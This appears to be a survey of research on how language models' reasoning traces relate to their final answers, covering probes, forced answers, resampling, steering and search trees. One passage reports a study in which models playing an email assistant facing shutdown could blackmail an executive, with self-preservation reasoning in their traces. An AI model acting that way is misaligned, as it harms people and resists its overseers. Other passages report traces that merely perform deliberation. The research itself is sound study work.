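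Researchers have to estimate which answer a model favors partway through its reasoning, because they can't observe this directly. Some stop the reasoning early and make the model answer. Others predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Still others change a single step and check whether the answer changes. Each method can miss something, so their results don't always agree.

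### Stopping the trace and forcing an answer

A researcher can make a model answer without further reasoning by cutting its trace short and adding the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Repeating this after every sentence of the trace shows how the answer develops.

Suppose a researcher cuts the invented Countdown trace after "So first I need to make 8 out of 25, 30 and 3" and makes the model answer immediately. The model might well answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, but it could have found the way to make 8 while writing that answer. A forced answer shows what the model can produce from the text so far, which can be more than it had settled on. The method can also miss a settled answer, because models get little training in stopping mid-thought.

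*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) forced answers after every sentence in reasoning traces from three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters. It excluded traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The "commitment boundary" was the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model tended to settle on its answer abruptly. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the benchmark.

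The researchers then changed random numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the first test removed everything after the boundary, while the second left the early text intact. Altering half the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text does have some effect on the answer.

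Where the boundary falls also depends on how it is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed at a given point only if its forced answer there and every later one are correct. By this standard, commitment came near the end of the trace. Models in that experiment often answered correctly straight from the prompt and then did worse partway through the reasoning, so an answer available early can later become unavailable.

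### Reading the answer from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. Researchers train it on finished traces, using the model's final answers as labels. Unlike forced answering, it doesn't interrupt the model.

A probe that predicts a model's answer may not be detecting a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several named candidates. Just before the model first wrote the name of a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that name 96.6% of the time, while a probe of the same design trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer but reached 85.7% one token before, so on this task it was mostly detecting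 the word the model was about to write.

The result reversed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where Han and colleagues could read Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the option it was about to mention. They don't know why, because the model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments.

A probe can also fail when the information is present. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, first tried a simple probe that used one token at a time. It correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers 32% of the time, barely above chance. A probe that combined information from all the tokens so far reached 88%.

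Researchers have to change the activations to test whether the model uses the information, because neither kind of probe shows this. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe could predict the answer from the last token before the trace on most of the tasks tested. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed the answer in more than half of cases, so the early signal did influence the result in those cases.

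### Easy and hard questions in DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Theater*, published in March 2026, compares probes, forced answers and the written text in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the text by reading the trace so far and naming the option the model was heading for, or replying that the text didn't show one yet. The easier questions came from MMLU and mostly required recall, while the harder ones were graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, which usually take several steps.

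On MMLU, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while Gemini could name the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model goes on deliberating in writing after its answer is predictable. They measured this by how much faster Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace than the accuracy of the other two methods:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
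|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences between slopes, so a value near zero means that both accuracies rose at about the same rate, even if one stayed ahead throughout. On hard questions, R1's text and its internal answer developed together. The contrast is much smaller for GPT-OSS.

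Some of the gap on MMLU arises because the researchers instructed Gemini not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" when unsure. The GPQA figures may be less reliable because the researchers trained the probe only on MMLU, and it was less accurate on GPQA. But forced answers, which need no probe, gave almost the same results for R1.

Two of R1's MMLU traces show the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. The other question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe at first favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 noted a difference between Python 2 and Python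 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU questions, the accuracy of a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. In the small models, answers forced by cutting the reasoning short were less accurate than the probes, possibly because the sudden stop disrupted those models' output.

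Scalena and colleagues disagree, reporting that the model family has a stronger effect than difficulty. Their choice of traces may explain part of the disagreement. They left out questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed most of the simple recall that makes MMLU different from GPQA.

An answer that looks settled may still be worth checking. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. If the full traces were right 90% of the time, the shortened ones would be right about 87%, with about a quarter more wrong answers. Some of that loss will come from the probe's mistakes, and some from answers the model would have corrected.

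### Backtracking and changes in confidence

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations reflect real changes in the model's preferred answer. They write in the abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but the counts in the paper show a weaker pattern.

In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. These traces had fewer changes of course than the others, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045. Backtracking alone occurred 0.001 times per step in the confident traces and 0.003 times in the others. The difference was similar for GPT-OSS, with 0.053 changes of course per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

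This is evidence that such phrases are more than a verbal habit, since a habit unconnected to the model's confidence should appear about equally often in both groups. But a model could also produce the same difference if it had learned to write "wait" on questions that look difficult, without reconsidering anything.

The researchers also tested more closely whether the phrases occur at about the same time as shifts in the probe's confidence. They looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring steps, and for changes of course within the next ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it did not. In GPT-OSS, the written change of course seemed to come before the shift. The timing evidence is inconsistent, because the patterns also varied considerably with the length of the window and the size of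 the shift.

One possible reason is that a model can reconsider an answer and keep it, as happens in most re-checks. Another is that writing "wait" leads the model into an argument that changes its answer many steps later. Resampling the text after such a sentence tests the sentence's effect on the answer more directly than comparing it with a probe's output.

### Steps that leave the answer's probability unchanged

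Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured when nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters committed to an answer on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, a method that turns a layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. At each step, they compared whether the model had committed with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text.

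The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the model, and ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 91.6% for a 7B model on MMLU-Pro.

Both measurements track the correct answer, but a model can also commit to a wrong one. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead measures when the model's preference becomes stable, whether or not it is right. By Li and colleagues' measure, a model that had settled on a wrong answer would never count as committed. A trace that only lists the options would count as having reached the answer, because the list includes the correct one.

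Li and colleagues call a mismatch a "confabulated step" if the correct answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 during it. They class 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches this way and interpret them as deliberation written after the model has committed to an answer. In a check of 314 traces, the preferred answer never changed during these steps, but this follows partly from the definition.

The criterion also doesn't require the model to have committed early. About 85% of these steps came from traces where the model did not commit at least two steps before the answer appeared in the text. In some of the mismatches, therefore, the answer may already have been in the text while its probability was still low. The team saw this pattern on MMLU-Pro.

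Better evidence comes from replacing the text of one such step with equally long text from a different problem and leaving the rest of the trace intact. Across 1,733 traces, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about two points. The flagged steps mattered less than other steps, but the difference is small because few single steps matter much in a finished trace.

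The effect varied by task. Replacing flagged steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, so the models were using at least some of them. The researchers also cut the trace at either a flagged step or a nearby one and forced the model to answer. On a logical-deduction task, accuracy was 8.0 points higher when they cut at the flagged step than when they cut nearby, but the choice made no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. Calling these steps padding is therefore more accurate for tasks with simple answers than for tasks that require long calculations.

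### Altering one step at a time

When researchers alter or delete a step, they can miss its importance if the same information appears elsewhere in the trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to solve this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in them. In both cases, they compared the original step with a version whose own numbers they had changed. After each version, they forced an answer and recorded the probability of the answer the model had originally given. Their True Thinking Score is

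½ × ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| )

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact. Testing only this case would suggest that the step hardly matters. When the earlier steps are altered, though, changing the step lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. It is well above 0.01 because the step can lead the model to the answer when the other steps don't.

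The researchers call steps with scores of 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in traces from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in those from Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% in those from Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces.

These shares probably overstate how much text is useless. The researchers force the answer immediately after each step, so a step that matters only later can get a low score. For example, choosing a good method at the start of a long problem may leave the final answer improbable for another 50 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some of the ways a step can affect the answer.

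They also tested whether models could do without the low-scoring steps. Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost it quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. The shortened traces may still have contained the answer, so this mainly tests whether the model can read the answer from them. As a stronger test of whether a model can learn to find answers without such steps, they trained the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average answer shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of a third, though the paper reports 66%.

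Self-checks can also have no effect on the answer. In some traces, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers despite the check. Steering the activations during such checks led the model to the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, so the checks had contained useful information that the model hadn't been using.

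### Measuring what training does to a trace

These experiments mostly examine finished models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether outcome rewards make a model rely more on its trace. Their main measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), uses forced answers. If a trace has T tokens, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of them, then

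CIR = (1 ÷ T) × the sum of JS(pₖ, p_T) for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else. The divergence is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − ½ × (H(p) + H(q))

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

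Take a trace of four tokens that ends with a probability of 0.9. JS(0.1, 0.9) is about 0.53, and JS(0.9, 0.9) is zero, so three possible patterns give:

| Probability of the answer after each token | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 |

A low score can mean that the trace had no effect on the answer, or that it settled the answer early and then continued. The measure therefore partly reflects how late the answer settles.

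A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the trace makes sense by itself. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

### Tasks that a model can learn without a trace

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 separate tasks, including Countdown, small sudokus, counting letters and rotating grids of numbers. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

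Across all the tasks, however, gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in the causal importance of the trace. Causal importance before training was a somewhat better guide, since tasks that started with a higher score tended to end with one. Gandhi and colleagues' experiments similarly suggested that training strengthened behaviours such as backtracking mainly in models that already showed them.

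To test whether the traces helped, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of the model to answer immediately, with otherwise identical settings. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote a trace were on average about five points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the models that wrote a trace were 18 points more accurate.

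Outcome rewards can explain this difference. If the model can learn a task without written steps, useful and useless traces lead to the right answer equally often, so GRPO does not favor the useful ones. If the task is too hard for that, traces containing the necessary intermediate results succeed more often and get more reward. In one extreme case, by the end of training on a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's trace read only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's template.

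Training on the most difficult level of the MATH dataset gave the opposite result. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point mark from the other tasks isn't a general threshold.

Even a trace that the model relies on can be wrong. One MATH problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5.

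### Two ways to make the trace matter

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Without the traces, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 or 512 traces, causal importance reached about 0.4, and accuracy also ended higher. Even two or eight traces helped a little. The model had evidently been able to use written steps on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone hadn't led it to.

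The other remedy, which needed no example traces, was to add either the causal-importance score or the sufficiency score to the ordinary reward. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks that the model almost never solved, because it contained no information about how to solve them.

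However, a reward for causal importance doesn't require the steps to be right. One model trained with it was asked for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote out two long lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557. The model could also raise its score by delaying the decisive step, because the measure is higher when the answer stays improbable for longer.

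## Whether stated plans and backtracking steer what follows

Most of the experiments so far measured how a step affects the final answer. A sentence such as "first I need the length of the diagonal" could also determine what the model works on next, even if the model would have reached the same answer by another route. If such sentences are only a verbal habit, removing them should barely change the text that follows.

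### Resampling from a single sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested this by having a model rewrite its trace many times from a chosen point. For each sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Keep the trace up to just before the sentence, and let the model finish that 100 times. The model now writes a new sentence at this point.
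3. From the second set, discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original. A small language model scores how similar the two sentences are.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, or how often a particular later step appears in each.

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a circle that passes through the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle. The diagonal is 5, so the radius is 2.5 and the area is 6.25π. When the chain of thought includes a sentence proposing to use the diagonal, 90 of 100 continuations get the right answer. The model then writes a replacement for that sentence 100 times and continues from each one. Forty of the replacements propose the diagonal in different words, so they are excluded. Of the remaining 60 continuations, 30 are right, so the original sentence raises the success rate from 50% to 90%.

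The researchers express such differences as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of q × log(q ÷ p), where p is an answer's share with the sentence and q is its share without it. If we count all wrong answers as one, the example gives 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. Without step 3, the result would be only about 0.21, because the 40 paraphrases would hide much of the effect.

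The same samples show how the sentence affects later text. If 95% of continuations calculate √(3² + 4²) with the sentence and 55% without it, the sentence makes that step 40 percentage points more likely. Both sets follow the same earlier text, so apart from sampling noise, the difference must come from the sentence. The method works less well when the earlier text already strongly suggests the plan, because few continuations then remain after step 3.

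### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt (including backtracking) changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8B Llama model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

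Forcing an answer after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. The reason is visible in one trace, where the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), so the right answer is 19. The model's chance of success fell over several sentences, then rose sharply when it decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't detect this rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

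In another trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 points more likely. After reaching a difference of 89, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which made five later sentences of checking or doubt 25 to 32 points more likely. The doubt steered the text, but the answer stayed wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the correct difference is 90.

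Planning may not be the most influential kind of step in every model. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled 50 times from each step in traces from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare. When the 1.7B model answered correctly with its thinking mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. The two teams used different models, measures and ways of dividing traces into steps, so it is hard to say why plans ranked lower here.

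Du and colleagues also found that similar sentences can have different effects. In one geometry trace, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" changed nothing, but a later remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged a sentence's importance from the text alone beat a simple baseline but missed much of what resampling showed.

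With thinking mode on, 61% of traces were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began, but this goes too far. Each continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance of success at the first step may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

### Which sentences the model attends to

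A transformer draws on earlier text through attention heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues looked for what they called receiver heads, which concentrate their weight on a few sentences much further back. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and self-checks, and very little to calculations.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same attention measure on a smaller R1-distilled model and also found that many high-scoring sentences were plans or reflections. This isn't independent support for the resampling result, because attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence matters. Self-checks scored high on attention but fairly low on resampling, and the two measures correlated only weakly across sentences (0.22). A sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score.

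Disabling the heads is a more direct test. When the researchers disabled the 512 of the model's 1,920 heads that were most like receiver heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. The receiver heads evidently matter more than others, though showing this required disabling about a quarter of all heads.

The team's third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for each later sentence. In the binary-digits trace, it linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the later remark that 20 and 19 do not match and to the explanation about leading zeros.

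### Why deleting a sentence can give a different result

Blocking attention to a sentence, or deleting it, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, while resampling lets the model write the rest again. Suppose the trace in the rectangle problem later states that the diagonal is 5. Deleting the plan from the finished trace changes little, because the 5 is still there. Resampling can show a large effect, because without the plan the model may never work out the diagonal.

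Deleting a calculation can have a large effect even when resampling it has little. Deletion removes a number that the next line needs, but a model that resamples from that point will usually calculate the same number again. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes resampling as a less local measure than masking a sentence. Both results can be right, because deletion tests whether the existing text depends on the sentence, while resampling tests whether the sentence led the model to continue as it did.

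Resampling can also underestimate a plan's influence, because the model may state the plan again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the trace. They tested four large reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, in a scenario where the model plays an email assistant about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. After a single round of resampling, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. When ideas were kept out of the trace, plans looked more important than other kinds. Statements about self-preservation took about one to four rounds to remove, and removing them made almost no difference.

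The team also inserted sentences expressing reactions such as doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while sentences that the model itself might have written at that point sometimes eliminated it. Yet the model changed its plan immediately after about 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the others. On MATH problems, the figures were 65% and 55%. Some of these changes would have happened without the insertion, but a model can evidently respond to an inserted sentence and still reach the same outcome.

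### Turning backtracking up and down

Researchers can also change how often a model backtracks without touching its text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had three R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters work on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked where they backtracked. The steering vector was

average activation around backtracking − average activation over all the traces

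On 50 new tasks, adding this vector to the activations made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Similar vectors controlled expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where this direction comes from. They fed traces from the R1-distilled Llama-8B to its base model and computed the vector from the base model's activations at tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each backtrack. Adding this vector to the reasoning model raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" about as much as adding one computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model.

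Training on R1's traces therefore seems to have connected something the base model already represented to a new behaviour. It is unclear what the vector represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it doesn't just trigger that word. But it is active throughout ordinary traces, often with no backtracking nearby, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did.

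These experiments show that researchers can control backtracking from inside the model, but not what purpose backtracking serves. The added vector makes a steered model backtrack whether or not it has made a mistake, and both teams measured how much the models backtracked rather than whether they had reason to.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested that link by planting mistakes. They wrote the start of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within two sentences. They compared the 7B base model of OLMo-3 with a version trained from it by reinforcement learning:

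| Model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The models thus write "wait" partly in response to errors, and training strengthened this response. But "wait" is still an unreliable sign of an error. If one passage in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 21% for the base model.

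### Suppressing "wait"

If the word itself starts the checking, banning it should do harm. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposed blocking "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and 13 other words during generation to shorten traces. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a longer list, which also included "I", "we" and "let", in two R1-distilled Qwen models. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt:

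| Benchmark | 1.5B, no ban | 1.5B, words banned | 7B, no ban | 7B, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The ban did little harm overall, and banning unrelated words instead gave lower scores. But the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens. Kang and colleagues found that the same 7B model needed about 5,000 tokens on average to reach its first answer on their maths benchmarks, so some of the gains may come from finishing within the limit.

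The models also kept checking without the banned words. One wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its solution. Asking a model to avoid the words, instead of banning them, sometimes made "wait" more common. On GSM8K, though, it led the 7B model to stop reflecting in many answers, which the ban almost never did.

A more selective ban blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that these low-probability uses mostly preceded reflections that confirmed what the model already had. Blocking them shortened the output and preserved accuracy, and the model could still use other words to begin a reflection it needed.

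Reinforcement learning can also improve accuracy without the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the models still almost never used the word. In another experiment, they taught a 1.5B model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces, then applied GRPO. After 400 steps, the word appeared nowhere in more than three million sampled tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word is therefore not necessary for checking, and outcome rewards do not always preserve it.

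### Changed and false subgoals

There is much less evidence on subgoals than on backtracking. The obvious experiment would be to change the 8 to a 9 in a trace containing "first I need to make 8" and record whether the model then tries to make 9. No published study appears to have done this. The resampling results show that plans influence later text, but they don't separate subgoals from other kinds of plans, and the 39-point effect comes from a single trace.

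Some experiments come close to testing whether early steps steer later ones. *WebAnchor* (2026) gave an AI agent that searches the web either a correct or an incorrect first step and let it continue from there eight times. On three benchmarks, the incorrect step reduced by about 24 to 31% the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed an unhelpful thought at the start of a reasoning trace and compared accuracy with and without it. Both experiments measure how much a bad start harms the final result, but the harm could come from following the bad start or from wasting effort on escaping it.

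The clearest case of a trace following a false goal comes from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), where the goal covered the whole task. The user asked an R1-distilled 7B model for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers injected the concept of an antibiotic. The model wrote in its trace that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, planned a haiku on that subject, and then wrote it. In other runs it invented a different story but still ended up with the injected topic. The later steps followed the goal stated in the trace, but the injected concept may have caused both that goal and the haiku, so the example can't show that the stated goal steered what followed.

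## Reasoning traces measured as search trees

A plan or a doubt can influence the sentences that follow it even if the trace as a whole is not a search. Whether the trace is a search depends on how all its steps are connected, so researchers have begun to convert complete traces into search trees and measure how large, deep and orderly the trees are.

### What a systematic search requires

A program that searches systematically does several things:

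- It makes only legal moves. In Countdown, it never uses the same number twice.
- It doesn't return to a position it has already dealt with, except to try something new there.
- It evaluates the leaves, which are the positions at the ends of its branches.
- It passes these values back up the tree, so that they determine its choice at the top.
- It stops according to a rule, such as reaching the target or having no options left.

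Passing values back up the tree is trivial in Countdown, because a branch either reaches the target or doesn't. It matters much more in games against an opponent, where a move that looks good can turn out badly once the opponent replies.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives a formal definition of systematic exploration that covers part of this list. An exploration is systematic if it reaches at least one goal and every step is both legal and necessary. A step is necessary if removing it would make the rest illegal or would lose a goal or a dead end. Dead ends count because ruling out a branch is useful. The definition leaves out evaluation. It also requires reaching a goal, so an orderly search that runs out of time first doesn't qualify.

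Some early comparisons between traces and search relied on reading them side by side. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, used two search programs to guide Gemini 1.5 Pro through one maths problem. One program used Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and less explored ones. The other always extended the most promising partial solution. The Monte Carlo search's record was repetitive, and the search abandoned partial solutions even though every completion sampled from them was correct.

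A published trace from OpenAI's o1 looked similar, with abrupt jumps, returns to earlier points and repeated steps. DeepSeek-R1's trace was smoother and contained more self-evaluation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to start over, and in the printed example it solved the problem correctly, then solved it again from scratch. Xiang and colleagues suspect that developers included examples of search in the training data, but they don't claim that these models search a tree while answering. A resemblance judged by eye on one problem is weak evidence even for their suspicion. R1-Zero also returned to earlier points in its traces, although DeepSeek had trained it without any examples of search.

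### From text to tree

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this kind of reading with a procedure in which Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each trace twice. On the first pass, it builds the tree by listing the partial solutions and noting which one each builds on. On the second, it records the order in which the trace visits them and labels each move as a calculation, a check or a backtrack.

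The invented Countdown trace would become a tree with two branches. One goes through 25 + 4 = 29 and reaches 32 but leaves the 30 unused, and the other goes through 5 and 8 to a valid 32. The leaves are two and three steps from the start, so the distance between them is five. Zeng and colleagues use this distance to measure how widely a model explores. One of the two attempts is right, so the success rate is 50%. If the model had derived another solution after the right one, that attempt would count as overthinking. If it had reached the same failed 32 again, the trace would count as forgetting.

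To check the trees, the team compared them with trees that people had drawn. The similarity of two trees is

1 − (nodes to insert or delete to turn one tree into the other) ÷ (nodes in the larger tree)

One missing node in a tree of ten therefore gives a similarity of 0.9. On the Game of 24, a version of Countdown where the target is always 24, the average was 0.943. On MATH-500, people accepted about 80% of the extracted trees at the first attempt. Ordinary maths problems have no fixed set of moves, so it is harder to say what counts as a separate option in a trace, and most of the later work has used games.

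The trees showed that reasoning models did better than ordinary models mainly by trying more varied solutions, not necessarily by making better attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever style suited the task, so training on tasks that needed exploration made models explore more. Zeng and colleagues also used the measurements to choose among several sampled traces or prompts. This raised accuracy on the Game of 24 by 6.8 to 9.1%, so the shape of a trace gives some indication of whether its answer is right.

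### Wandering instead of searching

Lu and colleagues argue that the reasoning models of early 2025 wandered through problems. They made models write their steps in a fixed format on eight tasks, so that a program could check them, and found eight kinds of failure:

| Class | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the problem's bounds | Reading characters beyond the end of a string |
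| Invalid exploration | Skipping part of the space | Listing only some of the possible orderings |
| Invalid exploration | Backtracking to the wrong point | Continuing from an outdated partial list |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting a position | Trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 over and over |
| Unnecessary exploration | Endless loop | Repeating the same attempts until the tokens run out |
| Evaluation error | Stale information | Grouping points that already belong to another group |
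| Evaluation error | Wrong calculation | Adding 7 and 8 to get 14 |
| Evaluation error | Conclusion that contradicts the trace | Deriving x = 5 and answering 7 |

They suspect that models revisit positions because the models keep no separate list of where they have been. Orderly search is still possible without such a list, since small networks trained on records of depth-first searches have learned to write out such searches themselves.

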